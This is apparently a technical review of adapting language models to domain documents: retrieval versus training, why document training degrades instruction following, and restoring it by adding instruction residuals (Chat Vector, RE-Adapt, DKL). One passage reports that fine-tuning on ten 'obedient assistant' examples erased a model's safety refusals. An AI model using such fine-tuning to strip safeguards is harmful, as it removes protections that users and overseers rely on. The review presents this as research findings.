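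The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors arose later, either because the selected excerpts lacked the relevant passage or because the model misinterpreted a passage that was there. Better search would not have helped much with the misinterpretations.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, went further by mixing synthetic documents with synthetic questions and explained answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and compared them with the same models using retrieval but no extra training:

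| Material | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | Llama | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Stories and articles | Qwen | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Clinical documents | Llama | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Clinical documents | Qwen | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial reports | Llama | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial reports | Qwen | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but several margins could be due to chance because the tests are small, with 400 clinical questions and 150 financial ones. The evidence for combining training and retrieval is stronger, since the combination scored highest in every case and beat retrieval alone by 9 to 10 points on clinical documents.

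Smaller models need more synthetic text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate that, on the stories and articles, a model with 14 billion parameters would need 102 times the original amount of text and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times. Both estimates come from extending a fitted curve well beyond the amounts tested at those sizes. Han and colleagues also left a fuller study of forgetting to later work, so the table doesn't show how much the training weakened other abilities.

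### Conditions that favour training

A sensible first step is to ask the unmodified model the closed-book questions with and without the relevant passage. If it already answers well without the passage, training would add little. If it answers well only with the passage, and the search reliably finds that passage, retrieval is cheaper than training and doesn't risk damaging learned behaviour. Retrieval is also better for facts that change often or need a citation.

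The case for training is stronger when the model has the right passages but still answers badly because it hasn't learned the field's language or how the field's parts fit together. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from the software company C3 AI, whose internal programming system is absent from public data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes. C3 AI published the figures to explain why it trains its own models, so they are not a neutral comparison.

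Training also needs enough text. Training on a million raw tokens may do harm, so the owner of a collection that size would have to pay for synthetic text or rely on retrieval. A limit on model size is another reason to train, as in German hospitals. Without that limit, switching to a larger general model may help more, since the original 24-billion-parameter model still beat the adapted 7-billion-parameter ones.

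Finally, the model needs enough use to justify the cost of the whole project, which can be far more than the cost of the training run. According to Lorica, the final run for Thomson Reuters' legal model cost less than $450,000 in computation, but the company's chief technology officer put the cost of the whole two-year effort at about $40 million. The model handles 5 to 10% of the workload in the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large sets of contracts, and general models handle most of the rest.

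## Why training on documents weakens instruction following

Training a chat model on a hospital's protocols can teach it about dosing, but a common side effect is that the model starts ignoring word limits. Researchers have offered three main explanations. First, documents contain no requests or replies, so they give the model no practice in answering. Second, training on them changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, including prompts unlike anything in the documents. Third, reinforcement learning, often the last stage of instruction tuning, may change the weights so slightly that later training easily undoes its effects. All three could be true, but the evidence for the third is much weaker.

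### Documents contain no requests

Suppose a protocol reads "Adults: 500 mg every six hours. Children: see the weight chart." Training on this document raises the probability of the second sentence given the first. It doesn't teach the model to stop after three bullet points when a user asks for three, because the text contains no such request and no end-of-turn token. This fits what Harmon and colleagues saw in coding models that answered a question and then continued by generating code.

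Training on raw documents can also change how a model responds in conversation, even though a chat template clearly marks the conversation. Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-8B became worse at answering questions after this kind of training.

With 30% chat data in the training mix, the final IFEval score was 79%, compared with 45% for documents alone. The chat data consisted of general prompts with answers from the original Qwen3-8B. The score on questions about the company was lower with chat data, at 36% instead of 43%. The higher IFEval score suggests that a lack of training on replies causes much of the damage, but the smaller share of documents in the mix may account for some of the protection.

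Lack of practice can't explain all of the damage. Some must come from further training itself, whatever the format of the data, because no mix kept the original IFEval score, not even one made entirely of chat. Even training on a model's own answers can do harm. Thede and colleagues also measured losses in instruction following after SFT, where every example is a request with a reply. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem in models that learn a sequence of new tasks.

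### Drift on prompts outside the new text

A model does not store hospital protocols in separate weights, so training it on them can also change how it responds to a request for a poem. To a first approximation, a small training step on new documents raises the loss on an earlier task if the gradients for the two point in opposing directions. This approximation is not accurate enough to predict the total effect of a full training run, which takes many steps.

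Let $L_{\text{inst}}$ be the average SFT loss on a set of prompts with good answers, $\theta_0$ the weights of the instruction-tuned model, and $\Delta$ the total change that document training makes to them. The second-order expansion is

$$L_{\text{inst}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{inst}}(\theta_0) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

The first term on the right is the loss before document training. In the second term, $g$ is the gradient of the instruction loss at $\theta_0$, so $g^\top \Delta$ is the change in loss predicted from the slope alone. This term can be negative, in which case it reflects document training that happens to lower the instruction loss. If instruction tuning has brought this loss close to a minimum, $g$ is small and so is the term.

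The third term accounts for curvature through $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Near a minimum, moving the weights either way along a sharply curved direction raises the loss, and doubling the movement quadruples the increase. A model can therefore get worse at following instructions even when the new gradient did not initially oppose the old one.

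For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, with $g = (0.1, -0.2)$ and a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Three possible updates have these approximate effects:

| Update $\Delta$ | Length | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in instruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | +0.010 | +0.455 | +0.465 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | −0.050 | +0.095 | +0.045 |
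| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | −0.100 | +0.380 | +0.280 |

The first two updates are equally long, but the first does about ten times as much damage because it mostly changes the sensitive weight. The third update is twice the second and does about six times as much damage as the second. Document training does not favor the second update over the first for doing less damage, because its objective does not include the instruction loss.

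The expansion leaves out third-order and higher terms, so it is reliable only for small changes in the weights. A long training run may move them well beyond that range. A given rise in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in IFEval score.

A result from Thinking Machines fits the drift explanation. IFEval scores fell during training on every data mix, but when the learning rate declined steadily towards zero, they levelled off and then slowly began to recover. The model was still training on the same kind of data, so the size of the weight updates seems to matter as well as the content of the data.

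### Which measure of change predicts forgetting

If drift causes forgetting, some measure of drift should predict it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several measures using a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to sort digits into odd and even. Then they trained it further on digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

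The summed size of the weight changes explained only about a third of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.34). When the researchers weighted the changes by their estimated importance to the old task, which is a rough stand-in for the curvature term, $R^2$ rose to 0.58. The best predictor was a change in the model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

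Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability distribution over possible outputs $y$ for an input $x$, and $\pi$ is the retrained model's. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the retrained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. The average divergence over inputs from the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

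The figure was 0.71 in experiments with language models, which included IFEval as one of six tests of earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In its results, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Neither study trained on plain documents, where this measure is harder to act on. A model that learns a hospital's protocols has to change its predictions on them, so the training is meant to cause some divergence on the new data. Ideally, the model's predictions for ordinary requests would stay the same.

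In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is possible. They define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. They used a frozen copy of the original model to generate text, then added a penalty to the training loss when the new model's predictions on that text differed from the copy's. They call the generated text self-generated replay, and producing it doesn't require the original training data.

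In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones, while self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting. Another test tried continual pre-training on a small scale, training a model with 205 million parameters first on general web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary training made the model much worse at predicting the web text, and the penalty prevented most of that decline.

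Given that definition, holding the old outputs fixed should prevent forgetting. The more useful result is that the models could still learn the new material. Forgetting was therefore a side effect of a loss that didn't penalize changes to the old outputs, and wasn't necessary for learning the material.

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters. The only larger model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Marek and colleagues trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting in that model too, whether the replay text came from Llama itself or from Olmo 3's pre-training data.

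Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text, however, caused more forgetting than training on Verilog alone. The researchers suggest that training on the Olmo text forced the model to learn another unfamiliar distribution. But they measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty protects instruction following.

### Whether the model runs out of room

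A model might also forget because its capacity is already full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. In their tests, a small model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. One pre-trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, even with the replay penalty.

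This could matter for current models, since developers often pre-train small ones for far longer than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for instance, was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter in its first stage of pre-training. That ratio falls between those of the two test cases, but capacity also depends on what the data contains, and the experiments used models about a thousand times smaller.

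Limited capacity explains little of the loss in instruction following in Thinking Machines' model. After the company restored the model's behaviour by distillation, one version scored 41% on company questions and 83% on IFEval, each two points below the best score of any version. The same 8 billion weights could therefore achieve nearly the best scores on both, although document training alone had not produced this result.

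### Conflict between updates

The toy example suggests that the direction of an update matters as much as its size. In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by training Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks. They compared various measurements of the weights with the drop in scores on earlier tasks.

For a weight matrix with update $\Delta$, they calculate $C = \Delta^\top \Delta$, which records the directions in which the update acts and how strongly it acts in each. They then measure the distance between two such matrices on a scale from 0 to 1 and call it geometry conflict. The conflict is 0 if the two updates act equally strongly in the same directions, and 1 if they act in entirely separate directions.

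Forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the size of the update and 0.30 with geometry conflict between pairs of tasks. The strongest predictor, at 0.59, was the mismatch between the tasks' updates and the model's current state, which is the result of all its training so far. Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how well an update fits the model that receives it, not just on how well two tasks fit each other.

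The correlation varied widely with model size, from 0.16 for the smallest model to 0.86 for the largest. It also varied with the training method. It was 0.70 for plain sequential SFT, 0.42 when a penalty limited changes to important weights, and weaker still with replay or merging.

"Conflict" is a slightly misleading name for this quantity. Because $C$ is the same for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, an update and its reverse have a conflict of 0, even though they would cancel each other. Two updates in separate directions have the maximum conflict, even though in the simplest picture they would not interfere. The measure may therefore track something that accompanies forgetting but does not cause it.

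Wang and colleagues also used the measure to control how strongly a merging method combines updates. Their method retained more than others that use no earlier data, so the measure has some practical value. But they studied post-training tasks, so it is only an assumption that raw documents behave similarly.

### Fragile changes from reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines gives a different reason why instruction following might be easy to lose. It cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network, and infers that further training on a large amount of data can easily disrupt those changes.

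In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. After SFT, only 6 to 15% changed that little.

The changed weights were spread throughout the network, not confined to a few layers. When the researchers repeated the training and allowed only those weights to change, the new model was nearly identical to the first and scored at least as well on their tests. Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of the changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

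Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of weights that training changes depends mostly on how close the training data is to the model's own outputs. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Reinforcement learning itself therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Later work suggests that the small subnetwork results largely from rounding. Models commonly use bfloat16, a number format that stores only about two to three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value disappears in rounding.

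A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, while a typical step in reinforcement learning changes it by about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format. The models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. In the original runs, reinforcement learning had produced updates throughout the network, most of them too small to change the weights in the less precise format.

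Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. But these studies don't show that reinforcement learning stores behaviour in a separate small network that document training could overwrite.

Small changes might still be fragile. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, averaged pairs of models with 7 billion parameters and tested the results on school arithmetic. Averaging two SFT models improved on their individual scores, while averaging two models trained by reinforcement learning produced a worse model. This shows fragility under averaging, which is different from training a single model on documents. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test later training either.

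The size of Qwen3-8B's drop at Thinking Machines also suggests that document training erased more than the effects of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had added only about 10 points to the IFEval score of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, so a similar model should lose about 10 points if document training erased only that last stage. Qwen3-8B lost 40 points, a much larger drop, though the comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently.

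A better test would apply the same document training to versions of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning. Jindal and colleagues measured a decline in instruction following in instruction-tuned models, but they didn't separate these stages.

### Erased or suppressed

A model that no longer obeys a word limit may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability and fail to use it. To explain how the second could happen, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new tasks. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) summarise that work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* as showing that a different prompt can restore a seemingly lost capability. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so in those cases the model must still have had the ability.

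In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about the people in them. They then trained it on questions about new people, and its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

They next retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The people were invented and the two halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not teach the model the answers to the test questions. It still answered about 96% of them correctly, despite the earlier training on new people. The model had kept nearly all the facts but had stopped using them to answer questions.

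They also found a similar pattern in refusals. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its identity to an obedient assistant reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. It seems unlikely that ten examples could replace everything the original safety training taught. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well.

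Palit and colleagues show that a model can lose an ability and then partly regain it during later training. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, whose hometowns and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. The model soon stopped recalling facts about the first group. As training continued, it partly recovered them, even though no one from that group reappeared in the data, and then slowly lost them again.

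Their explanation is that the network represents questions about different people's hometowns similarly, so learning about the new people shifts its internal state for everyone in the same direction, towards answers from the second list. Facts about the first group remain distinct from one another, but the shift hides them.

The network also rescales its internal state to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for information specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes, and training reduces it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the outputs, the early collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

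Palit and colleagues then tried a similar repair on OLMo 2 1B, a model pre-trained on real text. They removed the strongest component of the change to each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Repeated training on documents might similarly push every reply towards document-like text and hide chat behaviour without erasing it, but the experiments covered only facts.

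There is less evidence about instruction following itself. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes models that did worse on a set of tests that included IFEval after training on another model's answers. A small amount of training on data unrelated to the tests, meant to restore the original reasoning style, recovered most of the performance. The paper's tentative conclusion is that the models were using an unfamiliar style badly. However, these models were trained on chat answers, and training on documents may do a different kind of damage.

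In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired fine-tuned models without further training. They split the change to each weight matrix into components, kept the strongest and discarded the rest. On the tests where fine-tuning had lowered scores, this recovered about 81% of the drop on average, and the models kept about 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks. IFEval was one of the nine tests.

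Palit and colleagues removed the strongest component, which is nearly the opposite of what the other repair does. The harmful part of an update may therefore depend on the training and on the ability affected.

Abro and Tahir's method also needs the original model. Removing part of an update moves the weights back towards their old values, so this would help even if the damaged model had lost the ability completely. The result shows that much of the damage was unnecessary for learning the new task, but it can't show that the damaged model still had the ability.

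Recovery after a short round of training also doesn't show that the old behaviour survived, because the model may have learned it again. The RLHF Book's exercise showed that a model can quickly learn at least the basic chat format from scratch. The distillation at Thinking Machines also used the original model as a teacher, and it started from a model that still scored 79% on IFEval, not from the one that had fallen to 45%. Recovery does show that the damage is quick to repair and that the model can hold both the new knowledge and the old behaviour.

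Zheng and colleagues' design suggests a better test for instruction following. One could retrain the damaged model on some kinds of constraint, such as word limits and bullet points, and test it on others, such as banned words or JSON output. A base model with no instruction tuning should get the same retraining and test. If the damaged model did much better than the base model on the constraints left out of retraining, it would have kept some of its earlier ability. If the two did equally well, the damaged model's quick recovery would not be evidence that its earlier ability had only been suppressed.

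## Choosing the starting model and adding instruction tuning back by weight arithmetic

Developers often release an open model in two versions: a base model and the instruction-tuned model they made from it. Someone with new documents can train either one. Training the instruction-tuned version directly lowered the IFEval score of Thinking Machines' model by 40 points. A base model has little instruction-following ability to lose, but it still needs instruction tuning afterwards, and few people can repeat the developer's instruction tuning. It takes much less compute to train the base model on the documents and then add the instruction residual, which is the released instruction-tuned weights minus the released base weights.

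### How the addition works

Adding instruction tuning back by weight arithmetic is a form of task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023. They fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model on different tasks, subtracted the original weights from each copy, and called each difference a task vector. Adding a task vector to the original model gave it the skill for that task without further training, and subtracting the vector weakened the skill.

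Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, combine two such vectors. One is $\Delta_{\text{domain}}$, the change that document training makes to the base model, and the other is the instruction residual. The new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{domain}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much of each change to add. If $\gamma = 1$, the base weights cancel:

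$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{domain}} + \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{domain}}.$$

Adding the full residual therefore amounts to taking the instruction-tuned model and adding what the base model learned from the documents.

Suppose a toy model has two weights. Instruction tuning changes them by (0.4, −0.1), and document training changes the base model by (0.1, 0.6).

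| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Base after document training | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Both changes in full (α = 1, γ = 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Half the domain change (α = 0.5, γ = 1) | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| Half of each change (α = 0.5, γ = 0.5) | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The last model is halfway between the instruction-tuned model and the domain-trained base. When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1, the formula gives a weighted average of those two models, which is the simplest kind of merging.

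Training the instruction-tuned model directly also produces $\theta_{\text{instruct}}$ plus a change learned from documents, but that change starts from different weights, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the toy model's document loss is lowest at (1.1, 2.6), and training continues until it reaches that point. The change from the instruction-tuned model is (−0.3, 0.7), which undoes three quarters of what instruction tuning did to the first weight, whereas the change from the base model is (0.1, 0.6), which undoes none of it.

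Real training usually stops well short of a minimum, but it probably pushes the model in a similar direction. A chat model, unlike a base model, has learned to predict replies and end-of-turn tokens where documents would continue, so unlearning those predictions lowers its loss on documents.

The addition can still harm instruction following, because it moves the weights away from $\theta_{\text{instruct}}$ by $\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{domain}}$. A smaller $\alpha$ limits that movement. Fleshman and Van Durme note that Ilharco and colleagues' task vectors were nearly orthogonal to one another, which limited interference. They don't assume the same of an instruction residual, which covers many tasks.

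### Training Llama 3 on news

In October 2024 Jindal and colleagues compared the two starting points using Llama 3 8B. They collected about 2 million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, and trained on up to 1 billion tokens from them. For the residual route they added both changes in full. These are the scores after 1 billion tokens:

| Model | IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | GSM8K, flexible | GSM8K, strict | MMLU |
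|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 35.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model trained on news | 22.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 | 65.5 |
| Base model trained on news | 9.8 | 47.1 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| The same base model plus the residual | 37.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 | 67.5 |

Direct training did more damage as the amount of text grew. Its strict IFEval score was 29.2 after 100 million tokens and 26.8 after 500 million, while the residual route stayed between 36.8 and 37.5. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the residual can improve on the original model as well as restore it, but the standard error on IFEval is about 2 points, so the rise from 35.3 to 37.5 could be chance.

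The original model's score of 35.3 is low for a chat model, and a missing chat template is one possible cause. If so, the comparison between routes would still be informative, but the losses might be larger or smaller in normal use.

The GSM8K results are less favourable. Jindal and colleagues don't define their two scores, but they used EleutherAI's evaluation software. Its strict scoring normally requires the answer in the same form as the worked examples in the prompt, while its flexible scoring takes the last number in the response. If their scores follow these definitions, the model with the residual reached the right number but presented it in the wrong form on about 24% of the problems.

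The residual doesn't seem to cause this problem by itself. Adding a residual from Llama 3.1 to the Llama 3 base model without any news training gave flexible and strict scores of 75.1 and 75.0. News training widened the gap between the scores even in the base model, from 0.4 points before training to 14 after 100 million tokens. The articles may have made the model less likely to copy the format of the worked examples, and adding the residual did not fix this weakness, which IFEval alone would not have revealed. Under strict scoring, the directly trained model did better than the one with the residual.

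A larger omission is that none of the tests covered the news. The experiment shows that the residual restores most instruction following after training on a billion tokens, but not how much of the news the model could still recall afterwards.

The team returned to the method in a 2025 workshop paper, *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, which covers Llama and Qwen models and again trains on up to 1 billion tokens. Jindal's summary, *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), estimates that conventional instruction tuning needs nearly 2,000 times as much computation as the residual approach. The subtraction and addition each take one operation per weight. According to the summary, a 4-billion-parameter Portuguese model built on Gemma 3 already uses the method, but work on models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer is unfinished.

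### Borrowing a residual from another version

Jindal and colleagues also tested whether a residual works on a different version of the same model. Adding the Llama 3.1 residual to the Llama 3 base model raised its strict IFEval score from 9.1 to 37.5, slightly above the score of Llama 3's own instruction-tuned version. Adding the Llama 3 residual to the Llama 3.1 base model raised its score from 7.0 to 29.4, compared with 35.5 for Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuned version. A team with a domain-trained base model could therefore try the residual from a newer release before training again.

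The same exchange barely worked for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The borrowed residuals raised IFEval by 0.2 points in one direction and 1.2 in the other. Jindal and colleagues think the method works poorly on small models. But the Qwen models' own instruction tuning had added only 1.7 and 4.4 points on this test, so the residuals had little improvement to transfer. The models compared also differ in family as well as size, and two releases of one family may be less closely related than two releases of another.

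A third test used DocChat, a version of Llama 3 8B that another company had fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. DocChat's strict IFEval score rose from 20.9 to 32.9 with the Llama 3 residual and to 39.7 with the Llama 3.1 residual. According to Jindal's summary, adding the residuals did not harm the model's answers about documents, but the summary gives no scores for those answers.

### Chat Vector and replies in the wrong language

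A year before the news experiment, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used the same addition for languages that lacked good chat data. They trained the Llama 2 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the residual, which they called a chat vector, from Llama 2's English-centred chat model.

GPT-4 graded answers to 80 open-ended Chinese questions on a 10-point scale. The model with the chat vector scored 7.03. A model that started from the chat version scored 6.46, even though it had been trained on both the Chinese text and about 80,000 Chinese SFT examples. Giving the base model both kinds of training and then adding the chat vector produced a score of 7.37, so SFT and the chat vector can complement each other.

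Adding the chat vector also preserved some ability in English. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 7.04 on the English questions, compared with 7.91 for the original chat model and 1.64 for a model given Chinese SFT without the chat vector.

Huang, Li and colleagues also tested for harmful output, which is unusual. Without SFT, the Chinese-trained chat model averaged 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and the base model with the chat vector averaged 0.07. On questions about crime, 8.0% of the chat-vector model's answers were unsafe, compared with 14.5% for the model that had started from the chat version and received SFT. On insults, the rates were about equal, at 13.5% and 13.0% respectively. The chat vector seems to carry over refusals as well as helpful behaviour, although automatic graders produced all these scores.

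Adding the chat vector can also carry over unwanted behavior, such as replying in the wrong language. With the full chat vector, another Chinese model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, often replied in English, answering only 65.0% of the open-ended questions and 20.9% of the safety questions in Chinese. Halving the chat vector raised both figures to nearly 100%, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and the share of unsafe answers on insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model had received Chinese SFT before the addition, half the chat vector kept the replies in Chinese with almost no loss of quality or safety.

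The same subtraction can transfer other kinds of post-training. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses it, with an adjustable scaling factor, to add reasoning training to Japanese models.

### Scaling down the residual

Fleshman and Van Durme tested their method, RE-Adapt, on facts. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA, to train models on news articles from 2020. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, stored as the product of two much narrower matrices. They then asked the models questions about the articles, as well as unrelated general questions to check for forgetting. For RE-Adapt, they set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

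The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the exact reference answer:

| Model | News: original | News: trained directly | News: RE-Adapt | General: original | General: trained directly | General: RE-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 27 | 34 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemma 7B | 9 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 23 |

Only Llama clearly learned more news with RE-Adapt than with direct training. RE-Adapt's advantage was more consistent on the general questions, where direct training lowered Llama's score by 12 points and Mistral's by 9, while RE-Adapt lowered neither. RE-Adapt also helped when Llama was given a passage, raising its score from 54 to 59 with an ordinary search and from 58 to 64 when the researchers supplied the correct passage.

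These scores are weak evidence of instruction following, because a reply passes if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. A rambling model even has an advantage, since a longer reply is more likely to contain the answer.

Fleshman and Van Durme found that scaling down the residual ($\gamma < 1$) improved Llama's general answers without any new training. They infer that instruction tuning had degraded some knowledge from pre-training. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied the same adjustment in several model families. A weaker residual improved results on tasks with worked examples in the prompt, but it made instruction following worse on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to open-ended requests. So $\gamma = 1$ is the safer starting value for an assistant that has to keep to word limits and formats.

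The residual also compresses well. Fleshman and Van Durme kept only its strongest components, enough to account for half the variance in each layer. The compressed residual had between 19% and 30% of the model's parameter count, and scores stayed close to those with the full residual. This could save storage for someone who maintains many domain models, but the test again covered only question answering.

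### DKL and the embeddings of chat tokens

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues refined the method in *DKL* (Decoupled Knowledge Learning) in September 2026. They keep $\gamma$ at 1, train $\Delta_{\text{domain}}$ with LoRA, and choose $\alpha$ from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by testing each value on a separate set of questions.

DKL's main change is to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Base and instruction-tuned models can have very different embeddings for chat markers, which rarely appear in the base model's training data. If LoRA trains with the base model's embeddings, the finished model combines the new knowledge with embeddings that were not used during that training. DKL therefore copies the instruction-tuned model's embeddings into the base model before training and keeps them fixed.

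Both collections were small. One was an IBM technical manual of about 15,000 words, and the other was ten general articles totaling about 43,000 words. To each collection, the researchers added synthetic questions and answers with half as many words as the collection itself, and trained on them as if they were ordinary text. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. "Chat Vector" in the table is the researchers' own run of the earlier method on the same collections.

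| Collection and model | Closed-book: original | Closed-book: Chat Vector | Closed-book: DKL | Retrieval: original | Retrieval: Chat Vector | Retrieval: DKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, Mistral 7B | 53.7 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| Manual, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Articles, Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 11.7 | 25.8 | 50.4 | 45.5 | 54.6 |
| Articles, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 47.4 | 49.5 | 52.0 |

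Both methods taught the models a good deal from the manual. DKL led by only 1 to 3 points, which could be chance, since the standard errors were about 2 to 2.5. The clearest difference was for Mistral on the articles, where DKL improved the model and Chat Vector left it worse than the original. Results were similarly uneven on a second IBM manual, where DKL led in closed-book answers by 11 points with Mistral (41.0 against 29.8) but by only 1.5 with Llama. DKL's large gains over Chat Vector therefore depend on the model, at least among these two.

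To isolate the effect of the embeddings, Bhushan and colleagues also trained a version of DKL with the base model's own embeddings. For Mistral on the first manual, this lowered the closed-book score from 73.8 to 72.8 and the retrieval score from 86.6 to 84.6. The biggest drop, from 79.3 to 73.1, was on questions for which the search had missed the relevant passage. But judging from the published averages, only about 135 of the 313 test questions are in that group, so the drop is roughly eight answers. Chat Vector, which doesn't copy the embeddings either, scored 78.7 on the same group.

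Results for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B are similarly hard to interpret. Its closed-book score was 25.4 with DKL, 11.8 without the copied embeddings, and 23.3 with Chat Vector. Something other than the embeddings, perhaps the choice of $\alpha$, must explain much of the difference between 11.8 and 23.3, so the drop from 25.4 to 11.8 is weaker evidence for copying the embeddings than it first appears.

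Better evidence comes from copying only some embeddings. In Mistral, copying just the 50 that differed most between the two versions worked as well as copying all, scoring 74.1 closed-book and 87.2 with retrieval. Copying everything except those 50 scored 72.5 and 83.4, no better than copying none. This fits the idea that a few chat-related tokens cause the mismatch. Bhushan and colleagues still recommend copying all of them, since it requires nothing extra and avoids mixing embeddings from two models.

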